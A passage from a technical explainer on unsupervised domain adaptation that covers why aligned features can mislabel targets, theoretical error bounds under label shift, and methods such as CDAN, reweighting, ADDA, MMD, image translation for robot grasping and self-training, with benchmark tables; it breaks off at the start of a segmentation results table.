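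They trace the difference to the features before adaptation. House numbers vary a lot in colour, font and background, so a network trained on them already produces overlapping features for the two domains. Handwritten digits look much more alike, and a network trained only on them maps house numbers to a clearly separate region. Training against the domain classifier can move that region towards the handwritten digits, but the classifier is not given the digit each house number shows, so the domain loss can be just as low when a photographed 8 is matched with handwritten 3s as when it is matched with handwritten 8s.

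## Why domain-invariant features can still give wrong predictions

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) built an example in which the features align perfectly and the classifier makes no mistakes on the source but gets every target input wrong, because the alignment matches the wrong classes. They also proved that if the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains, perfect alignment makes some errors unavoidable.

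### A perfect alignment that reverses the labels

In the example, each input is a single number $x$. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. A rule that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 everywhere else classifies both domains without error, so the domains differ only by covariate shift.

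Now suppose the feature extractor computes

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \le 0 \\ x - 1 & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

This moves both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1, where they coincide exactly. But the labels now run in opposite directions:

| Input | Domain | Correct label | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | source | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | target | 1 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | source | 1 | 0.8 |
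| 1.8 | target | 0 | 0.8 |

A classifier that reads only the feature has to give −0.8 and 1.2 the same answer, and that answer is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same holds for every feature value, so for every classifier $h$

$$\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h) = 1.$$

The better the classifier does on the source, the worse it does on the target. With no source errors, its target error is 100%.

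Training without alignment would have been safer in this example. Suppose the model can only use rules that predict 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. The rules that fit the source perfectly have intervals that start at −1/2 and end at 0 or above. These rules mislabel at most half of the target, and the one whose interval ends at 3/2 labels all of it correctly.

This doesn't violate the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which says that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, half the divergence and the best joint error $\beta$. Before the map, $\beta$ is 0 because one interval classifies both domains correctly. Half the divergence is 1 because an interval that covers the target and an interval that covers neither domain disagree on every target input and on no source input. After the map, the divergence is 0 and $\beta$ is 1. With no source error, the bound is 1 in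 both cases, so it doesn't restrict the target error. The map has only moved the 1 from the divergence term, which can be measured with unlabelled data, to $\beta$, which can't.

This trade-off is general. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) state it as a proposition in *Robust Domain Adaptation*. If one feature extractor is richer than another, meaning that classifiers built on it can do everything that classifiers built on the poorer one can, then the richer one has at least as large a divergence and at least as small a joint error. Discarding information to make the domains look alike therefore relies on the joint error growing by less than the divergence falls, and nobody can check this without target labels.

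If the network maps each target input to $2 - x$ instead of $x - 1$, the two domains still coincide exactly, and the labels now agree too. Both maps give the same source error and domain loss, so the training objective has the same value for both. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and optimization path.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound without the joint error. In its place they put the rate at which the correct labelling rules of the two domains disagree:

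$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d + \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\; \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\right\}.$$

Here $d$ is a divergence like the one above, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the correct labelling rules for source and target, which are functions of the features when the bound is applied to features. In the reversed example the two rules disagree everywhere, so the last term is 1. The covariate shift in the inputs has become conditional shift in the features. The last term can also be large from the start, as in the earlier example of the sliding block with the wrong friction. Aligning the pictures in such a case can do harm, as happened in one robot experiment discussed later.

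### The cost of different class proportions

The second result needs no cleverly chosen map. Suppose that class 1 makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that reads them answers 1 equally often in both. Call that rate $r$. When the true rate of class 1 is $p$, a classifier that answers 1 at rate $r$ must be wrong on at least $|p - r|$ of the inputs, because otherwise the totals couldn't differ by that much. Adding the two domains gives

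$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \ge |0.5 - r| + |0.9 - r| \ge 0.40.$$

A classifier that is perfect on the source has $r = 0.5$, so it gets at least 40% of the target wrong. Always predicting 1 would get only 10% wrong. In the factory example from the start, where half of the simulated parts but only one real part in a hundred had a crack, the source and target errors would sum to at least 0.49 under exact invariance.

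Zhao and colleagues prove a general version that also covers features that are only partly aligned. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average:

$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q),$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root, $d_{JS}$, behaves like an ordinary distance. Write $Y$ for the labels and $Z$ for the features. If the labels differ between the domains by at least as much as the features do, then

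$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2.$$

For class rates of 50% and 90%, the average is 70%, and $D_{JS}$ is $0.881 - \frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.469) = 0.147$. With exactly invariant features, the theorem shows only that the total error is at least about 0.07, while counting answers directly gives a minimum of 0.40.

Almost all of the difference comes from the step of the proof that replaces distances with square roots of errors. Before that step, the proof adds up the distances from the true source labels to the predicted ones, from those to the predicted target labels, and from there to the true target labels. If the classifier answers 1 at a rate of 0.7 in both domains, the distances are 0.174 on the source side and 0.216 on the target side. Their sum, 0.390, is barely more than the direct distance of 0.383. The next step replaces each distance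 with the square root of the error on that side. The smallest possible error on each side is 0.2, and its square root, 0.447, is at least twice the distance it replaces. When two class rates are close, the Jensen–Shannon divergence shrinks with the square of the gap between them, while the smallest possible error shrinks only in proportion to the gap.

The counting argument also covers partial alignment. If the probability of any set of feature values differs by at most $\delta$ between the two domains, the predicted rates also differ by at most $\delta$, and the errors in the example sum to at least $0.40 - \delta$. An advantage of the Jensen–Shannon version is that adversarial training against a good domain classifier minimises that divergence.

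Giving each domain its own feature extractor doesn't help, because the argument depends only on the extracted features and the shared classifier applied to them. Zhao and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover every failure. In the reversed example, each class makes up half of each domain, so the lower bound is 0 even though the actual errors sum to 1.

### DANN's accuracy on digits rises and then falls

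To test the theory, they trained a DANN with a gradient reversal layer on four pairs of digit sets drawn from MNIST, SVHN and USPS (digits scanned from American mail). All images were greyscale and 16 by 16 pixels. On each pair, accuracy on the target peaked in fewer than 10 iterations, then slowly fell while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

They attribute the decline to aligning domains whose class proportions differ. A decline is consistent with that explanation, but the theoretical effect is small for some of these pairs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class proportions of MNIST and USPS is only 0.0066, so the theorem implies a combined error of at least 0.3%. A bound based on counting answers would be higher, but other causes, such as matching the wrong classes, could also produce a decline.

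Their additional experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the digit proportions on purpose. They removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and left USPS whole. Those five digits then made up roughly 23% of the source instead of about half, so with exactly invariant features the source and target errors would sum to at least about 0.27. The decline was larger than on the untouched data and much larger than the variation between five runs.

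The best moment to stop training a DANN comes early, but finding it requires labelled target data, which unsupervised domain adaptation by definition lacks.

### Aligning class by class

One way to address this problem is to give the domain classifier the network's class predictions along with its features. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) does this with a conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN), which combines the features $f$ with the predicted class probabilities $g$. The domain classifier can then compare target images that the network classifies as 8s with source images that it classifies as 8s.

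Long and colleagues combine the features $f$ and the class probabilities $g$ by an outer product, which multiplies every feature by every class probability. Suppose the features are $(2, -1)$ and the network gives class A a probability of 0.9 and class B 0.1. The domain classifier then receives $(1.8, -0.9)$ in the slot for class A and $(0.2, -0.1)$ in the slot for class B. When the network is certain, the features appear in one slot and the others hold zeros. Placing $f$ and $g$ side by side did not work when they tried it on two tasks, which they attribute to its failure to capture how features and classes vary together.

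With 256 features and 31 classes, the outer product has 7,936 entries. Above 4,096 entries, CDAN instead multiplies $f$ and $g$ by two fixed random matrices and then multiplies the results entry by entry, which preserves inner products on average.

Wrong predictions would put features in the wrong slots, so Long and colleagues add a variant that gives less weight to examples with uncertain predictions. Each example has weight $1 + e^{-H(g)}$ in the domain loss, where $H(g)$ is the entropy of the prediction, computed with natural logarithms. The weight is 2 for a certain prediction and 1.08 for one spread evenly over 12 classes.

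On Office-31, which has 31 categories of office objects, accuracy averaged over six pairs of domains was 76.1% without adaptation, 82.2% with a DANN, 86.6% with CDAN and 87.7% with CDAN plus entropy weights. On Office-Home, a harder set with 65 classes in four styles from clip art to photographs, the same four methods reached 46.1%, 57.6%, 63.8% and 65.8%. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, which introduced CDAN, suggests that the gain is larger on Office-Home because aligning domains without regard to class goes wrong more easily when there are many classes. On VisDA-2017, where the source is renderings of 3D models and the target is photographs, it reports 66.8% for CDAN and 70.0% with entropy weights. Some of the results for competing methods come from their original papers, so small differences are hard to interpret. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene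 Classification* (2026) applies CDAN to sound recordings from different devices.

CDAN works only if the network already predicts most target labels correctly. In the reversed example, the classifier gives every target input the label of the source inputs that share its feature, so the features paired with each predicted class also match perfectly across the two domains. The entropy weights don't help because they only reduce the influence of uncertain predictions, and these predictions are confident but wrong.

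In theory, CDAN's domain classifier receives no more information than DANN's. The class probabilities sum to 1, so adding up the slots gives back the features, and the network computes the probabilities from those same features. Bouvier and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equal when the domain classifier is unlimited and both domains share a classifier. CDAN's gains in practice presumably come from the limits of real domain classifiers, which may detect a mismatch within one class more easily when that class has its own slot.

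### Reweighting the source classes

Three of the four researchers behind the counterexample went on to propose a repair for the problem of class proportions. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, first extend the lower bound to any number of classes and to CDAN. They then replace the goal of invariant features with a weaker one, which they call generalised label shift: for each class $y$, the features should have the same distribution in both domains,

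$$D_S(Z \mid Y = y) = D_T(Z \mid Y = y).$$

Ordinary label shift requires the inputs within each class to have the same distribution in both domains, which fails for renderings and photographs because they never look exactly alike. Generalised label shift requires this only of the features, so rendered and photographed cars can look different as long as their features have the same distribution. It also allows a perfect classifier when the class proportions differ between domains, whereas exact invariance of the features doesn't.

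To aim for it, a network should match the target features to those of a reweighted source, in which each example of class $y$ counts $w_y = D_T(Y=y)/D_S(Y=y)$ times. In the 50% and 90% example, class 1 gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and class 0 gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Class 1 then makes up 90% of both the reweighted source and the target, so the earlier argument for an error of 0.40 no longer applies.

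The weights depend on the target's class proportions, which nobody has measured. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate them from the classifier's own mistakes. Suppose that on the source it recognises 80% of class 1 and 90% of class 0. Then 40% of all source examples are class 1 and get the answer 1, and 5% are class 0 and get the answer 1. If the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on the target, it will answer 1 there 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1). An engineer who sees only the 73% can solve

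$$0.40\,w_1 + 0.05\,w_0 = 0.73, \qquad 0.10\,w_1 + 0.45\,w_0 = 0.27,$$

and gets $w_1 = 1.8$ and $w_0 = 0.2$, the correct weights. With real, noisy estimates, solving the equations exactly can give wild or negative answers, so the method looks for the non-negative weights that come closest. It does this once per epoch and averages the result with the previous weights. It then multiplies each source example's domain loss by its class weight. The label loss gets a different correction, which makes every class count equally.

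They tested the method on the original datasets and on skewed versions, in which they kept only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes. The table gives accuracy on the target in per cent:

| Task | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN | CDAN | Reweighted CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 77.17 | 93.15 | 94.90 | 95.72 | 95.90 |
| MNIST and USPS, skewed | 75.67 | 83.24 | 92.54 | 88.23 | 93.22 |
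| VisDA, synthetic to real | 48.39 | 61.88 | 63.52 | 65.60 | 66.49 |
| VisDA, skewed | 49.02 | 52.85 | 60.18 | 60.19 | 65.83 |
| Office-Home, skewed | 51.34 | 51.83 | 57.61 | 56.25 | 61.24 |

Reweighting adds 0.2 to 1.8 points in these rows on the original data, where class proportions are similar across domains, and 5 to 9 points on the skewed data. Skewing the rendered images lowered the plain DANN's score on photographs by nine points but did not lower the score of a network with no adaptation. The DANN showed negative transfer, meaning it did worse than no adaptation, on ten of the eighteen skewed tasks with office and household objects, though on most of those ten by less than a point. In 100 further tasks with randomly chosen digit proportions, the reweighted DANN beat the plain DANN every time, and the reweighted CDAN beat the plain CDAN 94 times.

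Nearly all of the DANN's gain comes from the weights in the domain loss. On the skewed digits with the true class proportions, those weights alone raised accuracy from 83.24% to 94.41%, while changing only the label loss raised it to 84.52%.

All these figures are the best test accuracy at any epoch, averaged over five runs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to the plain DANN, whose accuracy falls as training goes on. But picking the best epoch requires target labels, so someone without them should expect lower accuracy from every method in the table.

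Matching the reweighted features gives generalised label shift only if the classes form separate clusters and each class occupies the same region of feature space in both domains. The reversed example breaks the second condition because class 1 lies above 1/2 in the source and below it in the target. In this example, the classifier makes no source errors and predicts class 1 for half of the target, so the estimated weights are exactly 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

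The second assumption is that the estimated weights end up near the true ones. This is circular, because the estimate is correct if the features already satisfy generalised label shift, and the features come to satisfy it if the weights are correct. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that once the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the estimate returns those same weights, even if they are wrong. Training starts with all weights at 1, so if a network aligned the domains completely before the weights moved, they would stay at 1. This didn't happen in their digit experiments, where the estimates improved steadily but never quite reached the true values.

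### When unlabelled target data can help at all

Reweighting and conditional alignment both add an assumption that can't be confirmed from the data. Recent theory explains why some such assumption is necessary. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study covariate shift and suppose that the learner knows how probable each combination of source distribution, target distribution and labelling rule is. The best possible learner then keeps the rules that fit the labelled source data, weighs them by their probability given everything it has seen, and gives each target input its most probable label. The remaining uncertainty about the target labels sets a lower bound on the error of every method.

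In one example, the source inputs lie on a vertical line segment centred on the origin, and the target inputs lie on a parallel segment one unit to the right, at an unknown height. The boundary between the classes is a straight line through the centres of both segments. Labelled source data show which side of the boundary is class 1, but not its slope. Unlabelled target data show the height of the second segment, which determines the slope, so the best learner makes no errors. Yet the two domains don't overlap, and the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence between them is at its maximum. The transfer is easy only because the boundary is known in advance to pass through the centre of the target segment.

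Without such a link, even unlimited data may not be enough. In another example, the inputs lie on a circle, and the boundary is a line through its centre that can tilt up to 45 degrees either way. One domain covers the two arcs that the line can cross, and the other covers the rest of the circle. A learner with labelled data from the first domain finds the line exactly and makes no errors on the second. If the labelled data come from the second domain instead, they fit every possible line equally well, and the best learner has an average error of 25% on the first, no matter how many examples it gets. The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence is the same in both directions because it is symmetric. Transfer between real datasets can also be much harder in one direction, as it was between SVHN and MNIST.

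Some results are more pessimistic because they consider the worst case instead of an average. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) proves a lower bound for a form of linear regression by constructing problems in which unlabelled target data contain no information about the quantities to estimate. In those problems, the error shrinks no faster than one over the number of labelled target examples, no matter how many unlabelled examples are available.

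Even labelled target data may not help at first. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies domain generalisation, where a model learns from several source domains and then has to work on a new one. In the worst case, labelled examples from the new domain don't reduce the amount of source data needed until there are enough of them to learn the task from that domain alone. For a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$, that number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the labels are noisy and with $1/\varepsilon$ if they aren't. At a tolerance of 5%, these terms equal 400 and 20, before multiplying by a factor for the complexity of the task.

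In worst cases like these, many rules are still possible after the learner has seen the source data. If the source data have narrowed the choice to a few candidates, a few target labels can be enough to choose between them. In the reversed example, a learner choosing between the map that reverses the labels and the mirror-image map that preserves them needs only one labelled target input. If the input 1.2 has label 1, the label-reversing map $x - 1$ is wrong.

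## Other ways to learn from unlabelled real data

The main alternatives to a DANN give each domain its own feature extractor, compare feature statistics without a domain classifier, change the images themselves, or train on the model's own predictions. All of them use labelled simulated data, and all but one also use unlabelled real data. Each relies on an assumption that links the two domains, and they fail in different ways when their assumptions are wrong.

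### A separate encoder for each domain

Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) that a shared feature extractor, as in a DANN, can make training difficult because one network has to handle two kinds of image. Their method, ADDA, uses two feature extractors, which they call encoders, and trains in stages.

Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation first trains a source encoder and a classifier on the labelled source data, then freezes both. It copies the source encoder's weights into a target encoder. A domain classifier then learns to tell encoded source images from encoded target images, while the target encoder learns to produce encodings that the domain classifier mistakes for source encodings. To classify a real image, the method runs it through the target encoder and then the source classifier.

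ADDA also avoids the vanishing gradient of the reversal layer. The domain classifier assigned the earlier real input at $z = 6$ a probability $p = 0.9975$ of being real, so gradient reversal gave it a gradient of size 0.0025. ADDA instead trains the target encoder with inverted labels, minimising $-\log(1-p)$, the loss this input would have if its domain label were "simulated". The gradient of this loss has size $p = 0.9975$, about 400 times larger, and pushes $z$ in the same direction.

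Inverted labels work here because the source features stay fixed. Tzeng and colleagues warn that if both sets of features could change, the domain classifier could flip its predictions each time the two sets matched, and training would oscillate.

The target encoder's starting weights also matter, because it has no labels and shares no weights with the source encoder, so it could match the overall distribution while mixing up the classes. *Improved Techniques for Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2018) points out that copying the source encoder's weights makes the two feature distributions overlap from the start and partly groups the target features by class.

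Tzeng and colleagues compared the methods on digits:

| Source → target | Source-only | Gradient reversal | ADDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 75.2% | 77.1% | 89.4% |
| USPS → MNIST | 57.1% | 73.0% | 90.1% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 60.1% | 73.9% | 76.0% |

ADDA did much better than gradient reversal when adapting between the two sets of handwritten digits, but only slightly better on house numbers, where the shift is bigger. Another method, which learns to generate images in both domains, did about as well as ADDA on the handwritten pairs but did not converge on the house numbers.

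A harder test adapted a network from colour photographs of indoor objects to depth images, which record distance instead of colour. ADDA raised accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%, against 46.8% for a network trained on labelled depth images, so it closed 22% of the gap. (The paper calls these averages over classes, but its per-class figures give 46.8% only if every image counts equally.) Accuracy on counters rose from 2.9% to 44.7%, but it fell on pillows and nightstands and stayed at zero for three classes that the unadapted network never recognised. ADDA relies on the source encoder already placing some target images near the right class, and the encoder had not done this for those three classes.

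### Which loss to smooth

Adversarial training is often unstable, and one proposed remedy is to look for flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Flat minima often help ordinary classifiers. In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) tested whether they also help in domain-adversarial training. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which at each update moves the weights a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

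On a transfer from artworks to clip art, CDAN scored 54.3% with no smoothing, 55.7% with the task loss smoothed, 51.0% with the adversarial loss smoothed, and 54.9% with both smoothed.

The adversarial loss behaves differently because the domain classifier has to measure how far apart the domains are. Smoothing its loss made it worse at telling them apart, so the feature extractor trained against a poorer estimate of that distance. For the task loss, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which is high where the loss curves sharply, rose during ordinary adversarial training, and target accuracy dropped. With a smoothed task loss, the eigenvalue stayed low and accuracy held up.

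Plain stochastic gradient descent reached flatter minima than Adam, which may explain why most work on domain-adversarial training uses gradient descent. In *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, Kharuk (2026) found that Adam recovered the target three times less accurately than gradient descent with momentum.

The gains from smoothing are modest. Averaged over Office-Home, it raised CDAN from 68.4% to 69.5% with a ResNet-50 network, and from 79.3% to 82.4% with a vision transformer. Two other changes raised accuracy more. The 68.4% baseline is 4.6 points above the originally published CDAN score, a difference Rangwani and colleagues attribute to a normalisation layer in the domain classifier. Switching to the vision transformer added another 10.9 points, though on VisDA-2017 the same switch lowered plain CDAN from 80.6% to 79.6%. There is also no automatic way yet to choose $\rho$.

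### Matching statistics directly

Another family of methods drops the domain classifier and computes the distance between the two sets of features with a formula. The most common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that is high when two features are similar. If $z_S, z_S'$ are features of random source inputs and $z_T, z_T'$ of random target inputs, then

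$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_S, z_S') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_T, z_T') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_S, z_T).$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the sum of the average kernel similarities within each domain, minus twice the average kernel similarity across domains. For a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the earlier example, a feature is 0 for every real image and −1 or +1, equally often, for simulated ones. Both averages are 0, so comparing means shows no difference. With $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2}$, the average similarity is 0.509 between two simulated features, 1 between two real ones, and 0.368 between a simulated one and a real one. The squared MMD is $0.509 + 1 - 2 \times 0.368 = 0.773$, so the kernel detects the difference in spread.

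The width of the kernel matters. With $e^{-0.01(a-b)^2}$, all three features look alike and the squared MMD falls to 0.0003. With $e^{-100(a-b)^2}$, the squared MMD is 1.5, but moving the features slightly hardly changes it, so training gets almost no gradient.

Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, therefore combined 33 Gaussian kernels of different widths. They took a network pretrained on photographs and added the MMD of its last three layers, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the label loss. Comparing every pair of examples becomes slow on large datasets, so they estimated the MMD from groups of two source and two target examples, which takes computation time proportional to the amount of data.

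On Office-31, average accuracy rose from 70.1% without adaptation to 72.9%. An earlier method that used one kernel on one layer reached 70.6%. Most of the gain came on the hard domain pairs. For instance, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.5% when adapting from Amazon photographs to webcam pictures. Accuracy rose and then fell as the weight $\lambda$ increased, so $\lambda$ still has to be chosen.

MMD is easier to train against than a second network, but both compare only the overall distributions of features. MMD therefore also fails to detect wrongly matched classes and is just as vulnerable to label shift. Later variants try to match joint distributions, or each class separately. *Bridging Simulation and Experiment* (2025), which adapts a classifier of concrete damage from simulated to experimental data, uses several of them as baselines.

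Matching within classes needs target labels, and the usual substitute is the model's own predictions. Kharuk tried this with a network that estimates the energy of air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere, from a simulated array of detectors. Both domains were simulated, so the true energies were available for checking. He sorted events into ten bins by predicted energy and minimised the MMD within each bin. A biased network put target events into the wrong bins, so training aligned events of different energies and made the bias worse. A model with no adaptation had the lowest discrepancy within bins but the worst results on the target.

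In the same benchmark, a DANN pulled the estimated energy distribution towards the one assumed in the simulator, which is the regression version of the problem with class proportions. Kharuk also found a way to choose a configuration without labels. He trained each configuration from several random starting points and measured how much the predicted energy distributions differed. After excluding settings too weak to change the network, he chose the configuration whose runs agreed most, and it was within 25% of the best one in every case he studied. This would help choose $\lambda$ if it holds on real data, which the benchmark doesn't test.

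### Making simulated images look real

Another approach adapts the simulated images before they reach the task network. A generator network translates each one into a realistic image, and a discriminator, a domain classifier for images, learns to tell the results from real photographs. The translated images keep their simulated labels, so the task network can train on them. *CyCADA* (2017) combines this translation with feature alignment and adds cycle consistency, which requires translating an image to the other domain and back to return the original.

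The generator may change an image's content along with its style. If it moves a cup 3 cm to the left, the label is wrong. *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. The grasping network takes a camera image and a proposed movement and predicts whether the grasp will succeed. The translator, GraspGAN, has extra losses that penalise large pixel changes and changes in the grasping network's internal response to the image. Another loss trains the generator to also output which pixels show the arm, the tray and the objects.

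They trained on about 8 million simulated samples and tested on six real arms with 36 objects absent from training. The study took 25,704 real test grasps, 612 for each trained model. With no labelled real data, the success rates were:

| Training data | Real grasps that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Simulated images | 23.5% |
| Simulated images with randomised appearance | 36.0% |
| Simulated images translated by GraspGAN | 63.4% |
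| 939,777 labelled real images, no simulation | 62.8% |

With 612 grasps the standard error is about 2 points, so translation clearly beat randomisation and roughly tied with the labelled real images. But GraspGAN used about 9 million unlabelled real images, ten times the number of labelled ones. Robots collected them in about a million grasp attempts, and the success labels were automatic. Labelling therefore took little extra work for this task, so the result is stronger evidence for the method than for savings in robot time.

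The savings show up better when the real data are scarce. Bousmalis and colleagues also mixed simulated data with varying amounts of labelled real data, and trained GraspGAN only on the real images in that amount:

| Labelled real images | Real data only | Simple mixing | DANN | GraspGAN and DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93,841 | 31.1% | 39.9% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 188,094 | 35.5% | 58.4% | 61.9% | 68.5% |
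| 939,777 | 62.8% | 65.2% | 71.9% | 70.7% |
| 9,402,875 | 67.7% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 76.7% |

A model trained with GraspGAN on 188,094 real images did as well as one trained on 9.4 million real images without simulation. A DANN without image translation got most of that benefit in three of four comparisons. Adding a DANN to randomised simulation was less reliable, lowering success in three of five comparisons.

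Simulated objects made of randomly joined blocks also worked better than realistic 3D models, by 2 to 6 points. Bousmalis and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptation does not explicitly address differences in physics.

### Making real images look simulated

Real images can also be translated to look simulated. In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) trained the grasping policy on one plain version of the simulator, with uniform colours and fixed lighting, and translated real camera images into that style while the robot was working.

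Unlike the other methods, their translator, RCAN, uses no real images. They rendered each simulated scene twice, once with random textures and lights and once in the plain style, and trained the generator to turn the random version into the plain one. Because both renderings show the same scene, the correct output is known for every pixel, which is not the case in unpaired translation. Like domain randomisation, RCAN assumes that a model trained on enough random variation will also work on real images.

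All the policies succeeded in 98% or 99% of simulated grasps. On real arms, with each robot attempting 102 grasps of unfamiliar objects, they differed a great deal:

| Training | No real grasps | After 5,000 real grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | 21% | 30% |
| Randomised simulator | 33–37% | 77–85% |
| RCAN | 70% | 91% |
| 580,000 earlier real grasps | 87% | 85% |

Before any training on real data, RCAN's success rate was double that of randomisation, but its lead shrank to between 6 and 14 percentage points after 5,000 real grasps, which take about a day to collect. After 28,000 grasps, RCAN reached 94% and the heavily randomised policy 92%. Randomisation seems to prepare a policy for further training better than its initial results suggest.

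The original grasping system would notice an empty gripper and try again. With RCAN's translated images, the policy rarely did, because small artefacts looked like an object between the fingers. It started retrying again during the 5,000 real grasps. James and colleagues had given the policy the original image alongside the translated one, and they think it learned to rely on the original where the translation was poor.

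Grasping from simulated data alone has improved since, though results vary widely by task. In *ARSTAG* (2026), one type of policy trained on generated demonstrations succeeded in 57.5% to 77.5% of real trials on seven tasks. Stacking small blocks and inserting screws remained difficult. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35% over four tasks with ten trials each. The robots and tasks differ too much to rank these results against RCAN's.

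### Training on the model's own predictions

Alignment and translation do not adjust the label predictor's decision boundary to the target data. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) notes this about a system that combines adversarial training with MMD, where neither loss evaluates the label predictor on target data.

Self-training does adjust it. A model trained on the source labels the target inputs, keeps the predictions it is confident about, and trains on them as if they were correct. These predictions are pseudo-labels. With $n_T$ target inputs, predicted class $\hat y_j$ for input $x_j$, and a confidence threshold $\tau$, the loss is

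$$L = \bar L_y + \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j:\;p_{\hat y_j}(x_j)\,\ge\,\tau} -\log p_{\hat y_j}(x_j).$$

Suppose a model classifies 70% of real inputs correctly. It is confident about 60% of the inputs, and 90% of its predictions on those are correct. If the confident predictions become pseudo-labels, 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but the model is right on only 40% of the remaining inputs, since $(0.70 - 0.60 \times 0.90)/0.40 = 0.40$. Self-training works if what the network learns from the easy inputs carries over to the hard ones. Many systems take the pseudo-labels from a teacher network, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the model's recent weights, and train the model on distorted copies of the images so that it can't simply copy the teacher's output.

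A single confidence threshold favours common classes. In street scenes a network may give roads a probability of 0.95 and bicycles 0.6, so a threshold of 0.9 produces many road labels and no bicycle labels, and the network gradually gets worse at recognising bicycles. Class-balanced self-training, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead keeps the most confident share of the predictions for each class.

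The main weakness of self-training is confident mistakes. In the example with reversed labels, every pseudo-label on the target would be wrong, and self-training would only reinforce the error. In his benchmark, Kharuk repeatedly gave the simulator the energy distribution that the network predicted for the target, then retrained the network. A few rounds cut the error from 0.113 to 0.045 when the first guess was bad, but the error rose from 0.055 to 0.062 when the first result was already good.

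Learning from a network's predictions on target data requires no domain classifier and can beat alignment. On VisDA-2017, Rangwani and colleagues list accuracies of 57.4% for a DANN, 73.9% for the published CDAN and 78.8% for minimum class confusion, a loss that makes the network's target predictions less ambiguous between classes. Combining the two approaches can also help, as adding this loss to their own CDAN raised its accuracy from 80.6% to 83.6%.

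### From GTA5 to Cityscapes

The best-known results showing this change come from a task in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene. The source data are 24,966 images from the video game GTA5, and the target data are Cityscapes, a set of photographs from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. In the setup described in *Category-Adaptive Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), the two datasets share 19 classes. The methods use the 2,975 Cityscapes training images without labels, and researchers measure accuracy on the 500 validation images.

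The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), averaged over classes. For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class or get its label. If 100 pixels show a bicycle and the network labels 80 pixels as bicycle, 60 of them correctly, the score for bicycles is 60/120, or 50%.

*Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) compares the early methods. *FCNs in the Wild* (2016) aligned features adversarially and scored 27.1. Translating the game images, as in *CyCADA*, did better than aligning features. The 2018 method applied the domain classifier to the network's predicted label maps, on the reasoning that street layouts look alike in both domains even when the pixels differ.

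Later systems relied mainly on pseudo-labels. ProDA, by Zhang and colleagues, corrected them by comparing each pixel's features with typical features of each class, then transferred the result to a network pretrained without labels. DAFormer, by Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, combined a teacher network with a pretrained transformer. Their later work extended it. HRDA added high-resolution crops, and MIC hid patches of the real image and trained the network to label them from their surroundings.

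| Year | Method | Network | mIoU |
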